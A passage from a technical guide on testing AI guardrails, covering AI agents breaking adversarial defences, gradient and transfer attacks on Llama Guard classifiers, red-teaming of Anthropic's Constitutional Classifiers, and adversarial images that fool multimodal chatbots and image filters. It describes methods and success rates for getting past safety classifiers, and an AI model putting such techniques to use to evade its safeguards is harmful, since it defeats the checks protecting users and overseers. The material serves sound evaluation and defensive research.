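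Breaking a defence is harder. *AutoAdvExBench* gave agents the code of 51 real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it cut a model's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. The work had four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on the real code in the March 2025 version, completed them for fewer and fewer defences:

- It got the model to classify images correctly for 31 of the 51.
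- It obtained gradients for 22.
- It ran a working FGSM attack on 13.
- It ran a working iterative attack on 11.

When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take steps but never found out why they made no progress. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. The researchers who built the benchmark had similar trouble, and could run the defences from only 46 of the 211 papers with published code that they started with.

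In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, up from 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier and AI agents have improved greatly since, so a tester could expect higher rates today. Even these results weaken the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. In the March version, the cost was at most $3.74 per defence, so adding an agent to a test is cheap. Any adversarial examples the agent finds count towards the worst case once the tester has checked them against the budget. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the defence works.

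## Testing a guardrail that classifies text

A guardrail classifies a language model's prompts, its replies or both, so a tester could in principle run MIM on it, as on an image classifier. But most of the conditions that make MIM work on images do not hold for text, and developers rely more on new prompts and on people paid to attack the guardrail.

### How a guardrail labels text

Meta's guardrail, *Llama Guard* (2023), is itself a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues started from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. Each input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation itself, and the required answer format.

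The guardrail outputs tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes as single units. The first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", the guardrail then lists the violated categories. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as a score, and an operator can block every text whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

A guardrail can make two errors. A false negative, or miss, lets harmful text through, and a false positive, or false alarm, blocks harmless text. Each has its own rate:

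$$\text{FNR} = \frac{\text{harmful texts passed}}{\text{all harmful texts}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless texts blocked}}{\text{all harmless texts}}$$

Lowering the guardrail's threshold can catch more harmful texts, but it can also block more harmless ones. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 misses one harmful text and blocks no harmless ones. A threshold of 0.25 catches all three harmful texts but also blocks one harmless text.

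Because most traffic is harmless, most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low. If a guardrail receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, catches 95 of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it raises 595 alarms, of which 500 are false.

### Text is not continuous

MIM's results on images depend on four conditions: the input is continuous, a small change to it preserves its meaning, the surrogate and the victim perform the same labelling task, and the surrogate resembles the victim.

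Text doesn't meet the first condition, because there is nothing halfway between two words. But a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a tester with the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. MIM could then shift the embeddings as it shifts pixels. The shifted embedding usually doesn't match any token, so the tester has to replace it with the nearest embedding that does.

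This last step can undo the whole attack. Write $e$ for the embedding of the original token, $e'$ for that of any other token and $\delta$ for the shift. If the nearest other token lies at distance 1, then

$$\|e + \delta - e'\|_2 \ge \|e - e'\|_2 - \|\delta\|_2 \ge 1 - \|\delta\|_2$$

When the shift is shorter than 0.5, the right-hand side is greater than 0.5, so every other token is further from the shifted point than the original token is. The tester then gets the original word back.

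Suppose each embedding has 1,024 entries and the perturbation budget lets MIM change each entry by up to 0.01. MIM can then move an embedding a Euclidean distance of at most $0.01 \times \sqrt{1024} = 0.32$. If every other token's embedding is more than 0.64 away, mapping each shifted embedding back to its nearest token returns the original prompt, whatever the number of steps and the decay factor. The attack success rate is then zero, even if the guardrail is very weak.

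A longer shift may not help either. The token changes to $e'$ only if the shift goes more than halfway towards it:

$$\delta \cdot (e' - e) > \tfrac{1}{2}\|e' - e\|_2^2$$

In a vector with 1,024 entries, a shift in a random direction typically has only 1/32 of its length along any given line, so it would have to be about 16 long to pass the halfway point to a token at distance 1. A gradient is not random, but it need not point towards a token. If a shift of 0.6 does end up closest to the neighbouring token, replacing the shifted vector with that token's vector makes the change 1, and the loss there may be quite different from what the attack computed. For images, by contrast, rounding altered each pixel's change by at most 0.4 levels out of a budget of 16.

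Rando and colleagues also point out that discrete text weakens gradient methods, and that people still find worse failures in language models than automated search does. Zhang and Wei (2024) reported in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* that adding momentum to a word-level search raised the search's average success rate on one open language model from 38.1% to 48.6% and slightly improved transfer.

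### Embedding shifts and typed text

A test that skips the replacement step measures only how the network responds to changes in its embeddings. For example, a shift of 0.3 in the embeddings might change a guardrail's answer from "unsafe" to "safe". Developers can use such shifts in training to make a model more stable, but a user who sends text through a chat window cannot apply them directly. Someone who can feed embeddings straight into the guardrail already controls the computer it runs on and could switch the guardrail off.

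Passing an embedding test can be just as misleading. If no shift shorter than 0.9 changes the answer, and the nearest other token lies at distance 1, the test has covered no text except the original. A guarantee up to a distance of 1.2 would be more useful because it would cover replacements by any token within that distance. It still wouldn't cover a rewritten sentence, which can have more or fewer tokens, or the same ones in another order.

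A tester should therefore report robustness to embedding shifts and robustness to typed text under different names. The first describes the model's internal stability. The second is what matters for a deployed guardrail, and the tester has to measure it on the finished text, after converting it to characters and back to tokens.

### Small changes and meaning

Changing an image's pixels by 16 brightness levels may be visible, but a dog still looks like a dog. In text, the size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) noted that deleting words directly often makes a sentence ungrammatical or changes its meaning. Distance between embeddings isn't a reliable measure either, because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar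 contexts and can have similar embeddings.

Editing a text can change its correct label. If an edit makes a threat harmless and the guardrail passes it, the guardrail is right and the attack has failed. People have to read the altered texts, or at least a random sample of them, to find such cases.

An altered prompt must also still work on the language model behind the guardrail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two ways of disguising requests on Claude Opus 4, using graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when they were plain, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. A disguise that gets past the guardrail can therefore make the model much less accurate, and the size of the drop varies a good deal between disguises.

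Testers also have less reason to insist on a small change. Rando and colleagues explain that turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, so researchers needed a limit that kept the subject the same. But an attacker who wants harmful information from a language model can write the request in any form and at any length. A tester may still allow only, say, two replaced words, but the result then covers only attackers who stay within that limit.

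### Labels and surrogates

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet use the same thousand labels, but guardrails have no standard set of categories. For example, Llama Guard has a category for guns and illegal weapons, while Inan and colleagues note that Perspective API, an older moderation tool that scores toxicity, does not.

Even for a single guardrail, the correct label for a text can depend on the policy. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated categories from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories it was given. The same text about weapons should then be "unsafe" under a policy that prohibits it and "safe" under one that doesn't. If the surrogate and the victim use different policies, they may disagree because of the policies rather than an attack.

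The surrogate also has to resemble the victim in more respects for text than for images. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) examined how transfer is affected by network architecture, the way a model splits text into tokens, word embeddings and model capacity. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between text-generating models to shared architecture and similar embedding spaces. A word that is one token for the surrogate may be three for the victim, so a replacement that is the nearest neighbour in the surrogate's embedding space can be a large move in the victim's.

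### A transfer test on Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested whether attacks on small toxicity classifiers transfer to a guardrail. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, separately on the Jigsaw and ToxiGen datasets to get four surrogates. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about minority groups. The attack was a version of PGD for text, without MIM's momentum. It shifts the embeddings and then moves them to the nearest valid tokens.

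As expected, the surrogates classified almost none of the successful adversarial examples correctly. Furniturewala and Zubiaga then gave the same texts to Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters). They counted a transfer when the guardrail labelled the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Transfer, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only | Guardrail accuracy, altered texts | Guardrail accuracy, original texts |
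|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | BERT | 3.1% | 26.3% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 1.8% | 18.9% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| ToxiGen | BERT | 14.6% | 42.2% | 60.6% | 68.5% |
| ToxiGen | RoBERTa | 8.3% | 30.8% | 63.6% | 68.5% |

The guardrail's apparent accuracy and robustness in the Jigsaw rows are misleading. Jigsaw counts rude and offensive comments as toxic, whereas Llama Guard 2's categories cover more serious kinds of harm, so it recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments. Its accuracy was still high because only 7.9% of the test comments were toxic, and labelling every comment safe would have given 92.1% accuracy.

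An attack cannot hide a comment that the guardrail never flagged. The guardrail flagged 6.5% of the 583 toxic Jigsaw comments in the test set, or about 38. The 26.3% transfer rate for toxic comments can only refer to those 38, so it represents about ten comments. The low overall rates on Jigsaw are therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the higher rates on toxic comments are too uncertain to use instead.

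ToxiGen is a fairer test because Llama Guard 2 has a category for hate. The transfer rate on ToxiGen was 8.3% to 14.6% overall and 30.8% to 42.2% on toxic texts. Some of these errors may come from rewording alone. The guardrail's accuracy fell by less than the transfer rates imply, so the edits must also have corrected some of its mistakes. A control with the same number of random word replacements would show how often non-adversarial rewording changes the guardrail's answer.

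Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran PGD directly on Llama Guard 2, and the attack succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts (80.45%). This figure probably includes texts that the guardrail had already mislabelled. Its accuracy without an attack was only 69.2% on a smaller sample, and at that rate it would have labelled about 1,384 of the 2,000 texts correctly before the attack, fewer than the number of successes. If the texts it first got wrong stayed wrong, excluding them gives a success rate of about 72%.

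That is still far above the transfer rates. Attacks that used the guardrail's own gradients fooled it easily, and the low transfer reflects the mismatch with the surrogates more than the guardrail's strength. MIM might transfer better than PGD, as it does on images, but this experiment did not include MIM.

### Ten guardrails and new prompts

Other tests use no gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

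Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The test had 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 64.7%, beating seven of the ten guardrails tested. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a guardrail that rarely blocks anything would score much worse on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both.

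The published percentages allow a rough correction. The new set had only ten harmless prompts. Assuming that a guardrail got all ten right gives the lowest possible share of harmful prompts it caught, and assuming that it got none right gives the highest.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
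| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drop for Qwen3Guard is real. Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so almost all of its 26-point drop comes from the mix of prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest published gap, 6.5 points, and has no clear gap after the correction. Young recommended it as a possible choice where new attacks are likely, but it caught about half of the harmful prompts and got only 65.7% of the harmless ones right.

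Young's test measures generalisation, meaning how well a classifier handles inputs unlike those it learned from. In a gradient attack, the tester starts with a text that the guardrail labels correctly and searches for a change that makes it fail. Young instead gave every guardrail the same fixed prompts, without adjusting them to any model's gradients or answers. The new prompts were also worded less explicitly than most of the public ones. They were not edited versions of the public prompts, so there is no original to compare with each failure.

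Qwen3Guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training, which would explain its high score on them. Young considered this possible but could not prove it, and the different style of the new prompts could also explain the gap. The margin of error on the new set is 8.2 points, too small to account for Qwen3Guard's drop. A larger concern is that Young wrote the new prompts expecting their styles to succeed, so the 33.8% score does not estimate how the guardrail would do against ordinary misuse.

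The wording of the instructions around the prompt also affected some scores. Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard varied by only one point. Young took this stability as a sign that Qwen3Guard had learned general safety concepts, but its results on the new prompts are evidence against that.

Some guardrails did not always return a label. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts, allowed 12.5%, and gave no usable verdict on the remaining 37.6%. In 11.1% of all its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would. Whether a response without a label counts as a miss depends on whether the surrounding software then blocks the prompt or lets it through.

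### How developers test deployed guardrails

Companies that run guardrails on their products also pay people to attack those guardrails, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guard its Claude models and are trained on synthetic examples. Claude generates these examples based on a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

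Anthropic first tested a prototype with 183 participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. On 10,000 synthetic attacks, a revised version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

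In a week-long public test of the revised version, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts to get past the classifiers. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal. The test showed that a determined person could find a strategy that worked on every question, which the average success rate from the synthetic attacks had not shown. The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways, because they learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

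Cunningham and colleagues describe the successor, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026. Its classifiers judge a reply together with the prompt that led to it. The final version has two stages. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, reads the guarded model's internal activations during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The table compares the system with its predecessors. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if it lets someone get answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

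| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

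The final system had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the system were no better than the separate classifiers, that many queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the queries are independent, but one person's attempts usually build on each other. The evidence that the final system improved on the separate classifiers is therefore only suggestive.

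A rate per query also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one does not set an upper limit on what a better attacker could do.

The final system would be hard to test with gradient-based transfer attacks. The probe reads Claude's activations, so an outside tester has no closely matching surrogate. Anthropic's staff could compute the gradients but would still have to turn the result into text.

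### Why the results are hard to compare

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out well and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. With images, the tester checks that the change is within the budget and the label is wrong. With language models, someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model for this. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. If a guardrail works much like the judge, the two can miss the same harmful answers, and the guardrail gets a near-perfect score.

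Anthropic's public test had a mild form of this problem. The grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of them. The error rate was small, but successes were also rare, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had come close to passing.

The argument applies less fully to a guardrail than to a chatbot, because a guardrail returns a label that a tester can check with a written policy and careful human annotators. But the attacks still have no natural limit, and a test is still hard to repeat on a commercial system that changes without notice.

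Rando and colleagues also consider the argument that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that demonstrations on real systems are useful for security, but recommend measuring scientific progress on narrower, well-defined problems. For a guardrail, such a problem might let the attacker replace a fixed number of words while the policy stays fixed. Two guardrails could then be compared, as image classifiers are under the same perturbation budget, though the test would not cover every attacker.

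### Measuring false alarms

A guardrail's miss rate means little without its false-positive rate, and the false-positive rate depends on whose requests the tester samples. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The same kinds of systems refused 0.036% to 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their version of the older design, and the two intermediate systems refused a smaller share of requests than the final one. All these production figures count every refused request, including harmful ones, so the share of harmless requests refused could be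 somewhat lower.

A false-positive rate averaged over all traffic can also hide that a guardrail wrongly blocks some users, such as biologists, far more often than others, such as novelists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would stop many legitimate ones. It had deliberately widened the "safety margin", the harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model's score on the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active.

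Confirming a low false-alarm rate requires a large sample. If a guardrail flags none of $n$ harmless texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless texts with no false alarms. The 510 harmless prompts in Young's test could at best have shown a rate below 0.6%.

### What to report

A report on a text guardrail should let another tester repeat the measurement and see which attackers it covers. It should include:

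- the guardrail's version, policy, threshold and instruction wording, and what the system does when the guardrail returns no clear label
- the false-negative and false-positive rates separately, each with the number of texts and their source, and with separate false-positive rates for fields such as medicine and biology
- the guardrail's labels on the original texts, so that readers can subtract errors it makes without an attack
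- whether the altered inputs were text that a user could type, with any results for embedding shifts kept apart
- how many altered texts people checked, and how many still deserved their original label
- for a transfer test, the surrogate's policy and tokeniser, the success rate on the surrogate, and a control with random word replacements
- for red-teaming, the hours, the number of attempts, the participants' experience and the feedback they received, along with any successes outside the formal programme.

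The tester should fix the threshold on one set of harmless texts, then measure the false-positive rate and the miss rate on other texts. Otherwise a developer could see the results and then lower the miss rate by blocking more texts. If two guardrails have different false-positive rates, the tester can adjust their thresholds until the rates match on the same harmless texts, and then compare their miss rates.

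## Testing a guardrail that accepts images

Images avoid most of the problems that text poses for a gradient attack. Pixel values are nearly continuous, small changes to them leave the subject recognisable, and a suitable surrogate model is easier to find. Many multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, use a public image encoder such as CLIP or one much like it. A tester can download a public encoder and compute its gradients.

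### From pixels to an answer

A multimodal model first resizes the image. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guardrail for conversations about images, turns the image into four pieces of 560 by 560 pixels (Chi, Karn and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, 2024). An image encoder then computes an embedding for the whole image and usually one for each small patch. A connector, often a small network, converts these embeddings into a form that the language model can use. The language model processes them together with the user's text and writes a reply, which in a guardrail is "safe" or "unsafe". Some simpler image filters apply a small classifier directly to the encoder's output.

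A tester can measure the loss at the encoder or at the end of this path. At the end, the loss depends on the probability of a particular text, such as a false description or the label "safe". At the encoder, an untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from that of the original image:

$$\max_{x^*} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|f_k(x^*) - f_k(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

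Here $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are the surrogate encoders. A targeted attack instead pulls the embedding towards that of another image.

With the untargeted loss, MIM cannot change the image because it starts from the original, where the two embeddings are equal and the gradient of their squared distance is zero. The tester needs to use a random start or apply a random transformation to the image before computing each gradient.

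An altered image can make the model describe the wrong thing, make a filter mislabel the image, or make the model answer a request it would normally refuse.

### Wrong descriptions

Dong, first author of the MIM paper, later tested commercial chatbots with Chen and colleagues. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), they altered 100 images from the NIPS 2017 competition with a budget of 16/255 and asked Bard to describe them. They used SSA-CWA, a transfer attack that varies the image's frequencies and looks for flat maxima shared by several surrogate models. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, not if it only got a colour or a count wrong.

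The attack succeeded on 22% of the images when the loss was measured at three public encoders, and on 10% when it was measured on the text generated by three small multimodal models. Dong and colleagues suggested that commercial and public models have similar encoders but very different language models. They then tried the images from the encoder attack on three other chatbots.

| Chatbot | Wrong description | Refused to describe | Either |
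|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 56% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 86% |

The ranking depends on how the tester counts refusals. Bing Chat often detected the noise and refused to answer, so it gave fewer wrong descriptions than GPT-4V but more often failed to give a correct one. On unaltered images, no chatbot gave a wrong description more than 4% of the time.

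Those chatbots are now obsolete, but current models have the same weakness. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* set the harder goal of making a model describe one image as if it showed the subject of another. Its attack, IAU-FOA, used five public surrogate models, including three versions of CLIP, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. In August 2026 the researchers tried 1,000 altered images on each of five recent commercial models. The success rate was 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

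Two other papers report similar results. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no more robust. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, used through their ordinary web interfaces, describing an altered image of a panda as a dog.

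### Wrong labels from image filters

Bard refused images that contained faces or that its toxicity filter classified as violent, bloody or pornographic. Dong and colleagues tested both filters. When they changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, Bard described 4% of the altered face images from one photo collection and 8% from another. With a limit of 32/255, the rates were 7% and 38%. The published table gives no rate for unaltered faces, so it does not show how many the face filter would have missed without the changes.

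The toxicity filter let through 36 of 100 altered images. The researchers reused the encoder loss because some public toxicity detectors are linear classifiers on top of an encoder such as CLIP. Such a detector computes a score $w \cdot f(x) + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If an attack shifts the embedding by $\Delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \Delta$, so only the part of the shift along $w$ affects the score. The rest of the embedding can stay accurate enough for a correct description, and in some cases Bard described the image correctly after the filter let it through.

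Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision with full access to its weights. They ran PGD, which lacks MIM's accumulator, for up to 100 steps on the images in 100 harmful conversations. The table shows how often the guardrail then judged the harmful content safe.

| Task | No attack | 8/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the user's prompt | 21% | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| Judging the model's reply | 6% | 22% | 27% | 27% |

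The attack at 8/255 fooled the guardrail on 62% of the prompts it had caught and 17% of the replies, assuming the conversations it first got wrong stayed wrong. The attack works less well on replies because it leaves their text unchanged, and the guardrail relies mainly on that text. Chi and colleagues recommend checking both prompts and replies.

Results at the two larger budgets are harder to interpret. At 128/255 an attack can turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle. If a request was harmful only because of what the photograph showed, "safe" may then be the correct label.

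Even the 8/255 result may understate the weakness. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, the step size of 0.1 was larger than each pixel's full permitted range of 16/255, or about 0.063. Each step would then have moved nearly every pixel to one end of its range, and smaller steps might have found more errors.

The image attack was not clearly stronger than the text attack here, despite the advantage images offer for gradient-based attacks. On a separate set of 100 text-only conversations, a gradient-guided text attack raised the share of harmful prompts judged safe from 4% to 72%. But that attack could append arbitrary text, whereas PGD at 8/255 had to keep the image nearly the same.

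Chi and colleagues did not test the opposite error, a false alarm on a harmless image, because it did "not seem to be a useful goal" for an attacker. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, arguing that if someone spread altered photographs online, a guardrail could block ordinary users who included them in their requests.

Shi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other guardrails. They ran PGD without momentum, combining a loss at the encoder with one on the guardrail's verdict. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the images caused false alarms in 75.6% to 85.9% of cases on the guardrail they were made for, and in 0.7% to 3.7% of cases on the other guardrails.

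The false-alarm rate also depended on the user's text. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, it was 98.9% with the requests used to make the images and 82.8% with new, realistic ones. With an earlier attack, the rate fell from 96.5% to 68.7%. A tester should therefore pair each image with requests that were not used to make it.

### Dropped refusals

Making a model abandon a refusal is a different task from making it misread an image. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied the first task on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They looked for a single image that would make a model give useful answers to many harmful requests. The image could start as random noise, so the study did not test small changes to an existing image.

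The attack always worked within 500 steps on the surrogate, the model whose gradients it used, but it hardly transferred to other models. Transfer was no better to models that shared an encoder or a language model with the surrogate. Attacking eight models at once produced an image that worked on all eight, but it did not improve transfer to others.

The attack transferred partially only between near-copies. In one test, the models had the same starting weights but different amounts of training data. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 100% for being both harmful and useful. The average rose from about 15% before the attack to about 87.5% on the attacked model and 40% to 60% on its near-copies. An attack on eight such near-copies together transferred strongly to most of the others. It still failed on a model that had the same starting weights but went through an extra training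 stage, in which only the connector changed at first.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that image attacks fail to transfer between models because an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512 by 512 colour image has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible versions, so it is easy to find one that works on a particular model but not on others. This cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also choose from an enormous number of images and often transfer.

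Later results vary more. *SmoothGuard* (2025), a paper on a defence, also found limited transfer and used a separate adversarial image for each model. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports more success with images made on Qwen-VL at a budget of 32/255, twice the usual limit. Across four sets of harmful requests, these images succeeded on average 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier attack succeeded 5.9% to 11.6% of the time. The comparison gives no success rate for unaltered images, and all three models are old.

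### Why the results differ

Shi and colleagues attribute their low transfer rates to differences between encoders. That is plausible, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks can fail to transfer even between models that share an encoder. The training they describe adjusts only the connector and the language model, so two such models should compute the same embeddings from the same image. If an attack works on only one of them, the transfer failed because of differences after the encoder.

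Where the tester measures the loss therefore matters. An attack on the encoder's output changes the information that reaches the rest of the system, and a similar encoder is likely to pass on a similar error. An attack on the final text can exploit how one connector and language model respond. The 22% and 10% success rates on Bard fit this explanation, although the two attacks also used different surrogates.

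The attacker's goal also matters, since targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. A similar difference may apply to filters. Most images are harmless, so a large shift in almost any direction might move a forbidden image out of the region that a filter labels unsafe. To cause a false alarm, a harmless image has to move into that smaller region. This could explain part of the gap between the 36% success rate on Bard's toxicity filter and the transfer rates below 4% between guardrails. But Dong and colleagues also designed their attack for transfer and used several surrogates, while Shi and colleagues used one guardrail at a time and regarded low transfer as an advantage, because an attacker running a rival service would not want to disrupt its own guardrail.

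Success rates also depend on how success is judged. In the IAU-FOA tests, each commercial model described both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions. A score of 0.5 or higher counted as a success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* used a threshold of 0.3 in its tests of defences, so a score of 0.4 would count as a success there but not in the IAU-FOA tests.

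Refusals are even harder to judge. Niu and others reported successful transfer, but they counted any answer that did not begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count. They also did not report success rates without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the paper's example requests to the same model without an image and got almost the same answer.

Processing an image before it reaches the model weakens attacks, but the measured effects are too small to explain transfer rates near zero. On six commercial models, IAU-FOA succeeded 85.5% of the time without extra processing, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after DISCO, a learned method for cleaning images. Shi and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the success rate of direct attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision at 8/255 from 78.4% to 61.4%.

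Resizing can have a larger effect. If a system shrinks a photograph from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 21 old ones, so the perturbation's increases and decreases in pixel values partly cancel. Bard's face filter was harder to fool with 1,024 by 1,024 photographs than with 250 by 250 ones. Dong and colleagues suggested resolution as the reason, but the two photo collections may differ in other ways.

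None of these studies shows how much MIM's momentum contributes. Schaeffer and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that also averages past gradients, and still saw almost no transfer. The published settings for IAU-FOA include 300 steps of 1/255 but no decay factor. A tester could measure the effect of momentum on a guardrail test by running the same attack with $\mu = 0$ and $\mu = 1$, keeping the surrogates, loss and images fixed.

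### What a failed transfer attack means

A failed transfer attack shows that one set of altered images did not work on one version of a system, which is little evidence that other attacks would fail. In the main IAU-FOA comparison, IAU-FOA succeeded on 75.0% of images across six commercial models, while an older method called COA succeeded on 0.1% with the same surrogates, budget, number of steps and image pairs. A tester who had run only COA might have concluded that these models were almost immune.

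The transfer rate is even less informative about direct attacks. Images made using the other three guardrails fooled Llama Guard 3 Vision less than 4% of the time, while images made using its own gradients fooled it 82.8% of the time. Anyone can download its weights, so its transfer rate does not measure the risk from a capable attacker. For an open guardrail, or one that the tester's own organisation runs, the white-box test should come first.

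If the guardrail is closed, the tester should first check the saved and resized images on the surrogates, as in any transfer test. If the images work there, trying several encoders and a stronger attack makes a failed attack on the guardrail more informative. Even then, if none of 100 images succeeds, the attack's true success rate could be about 3%.

The tester also has to limit the conclusion to the kind of failure the test measured. For example, a model may keep refusing harmful requests but still describe a panda as a dog. A filter that catches forbidden images may also raise false alarms on harmless ones.

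Testing a guardrail and the model behind it separately can also be misleading. Chi and colleagues count it as an advantage that an attacker must get past both. If each fails on 10% of altered images, both will fail on 1% if their failures are independent, but on 10% if they fail on the same images. Llama Guard 3 Vision is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision, so the two may make some of the same errors. A tester can check for overlap by running the same altered images through the guardrail and the model behind it and counting how many get past both.
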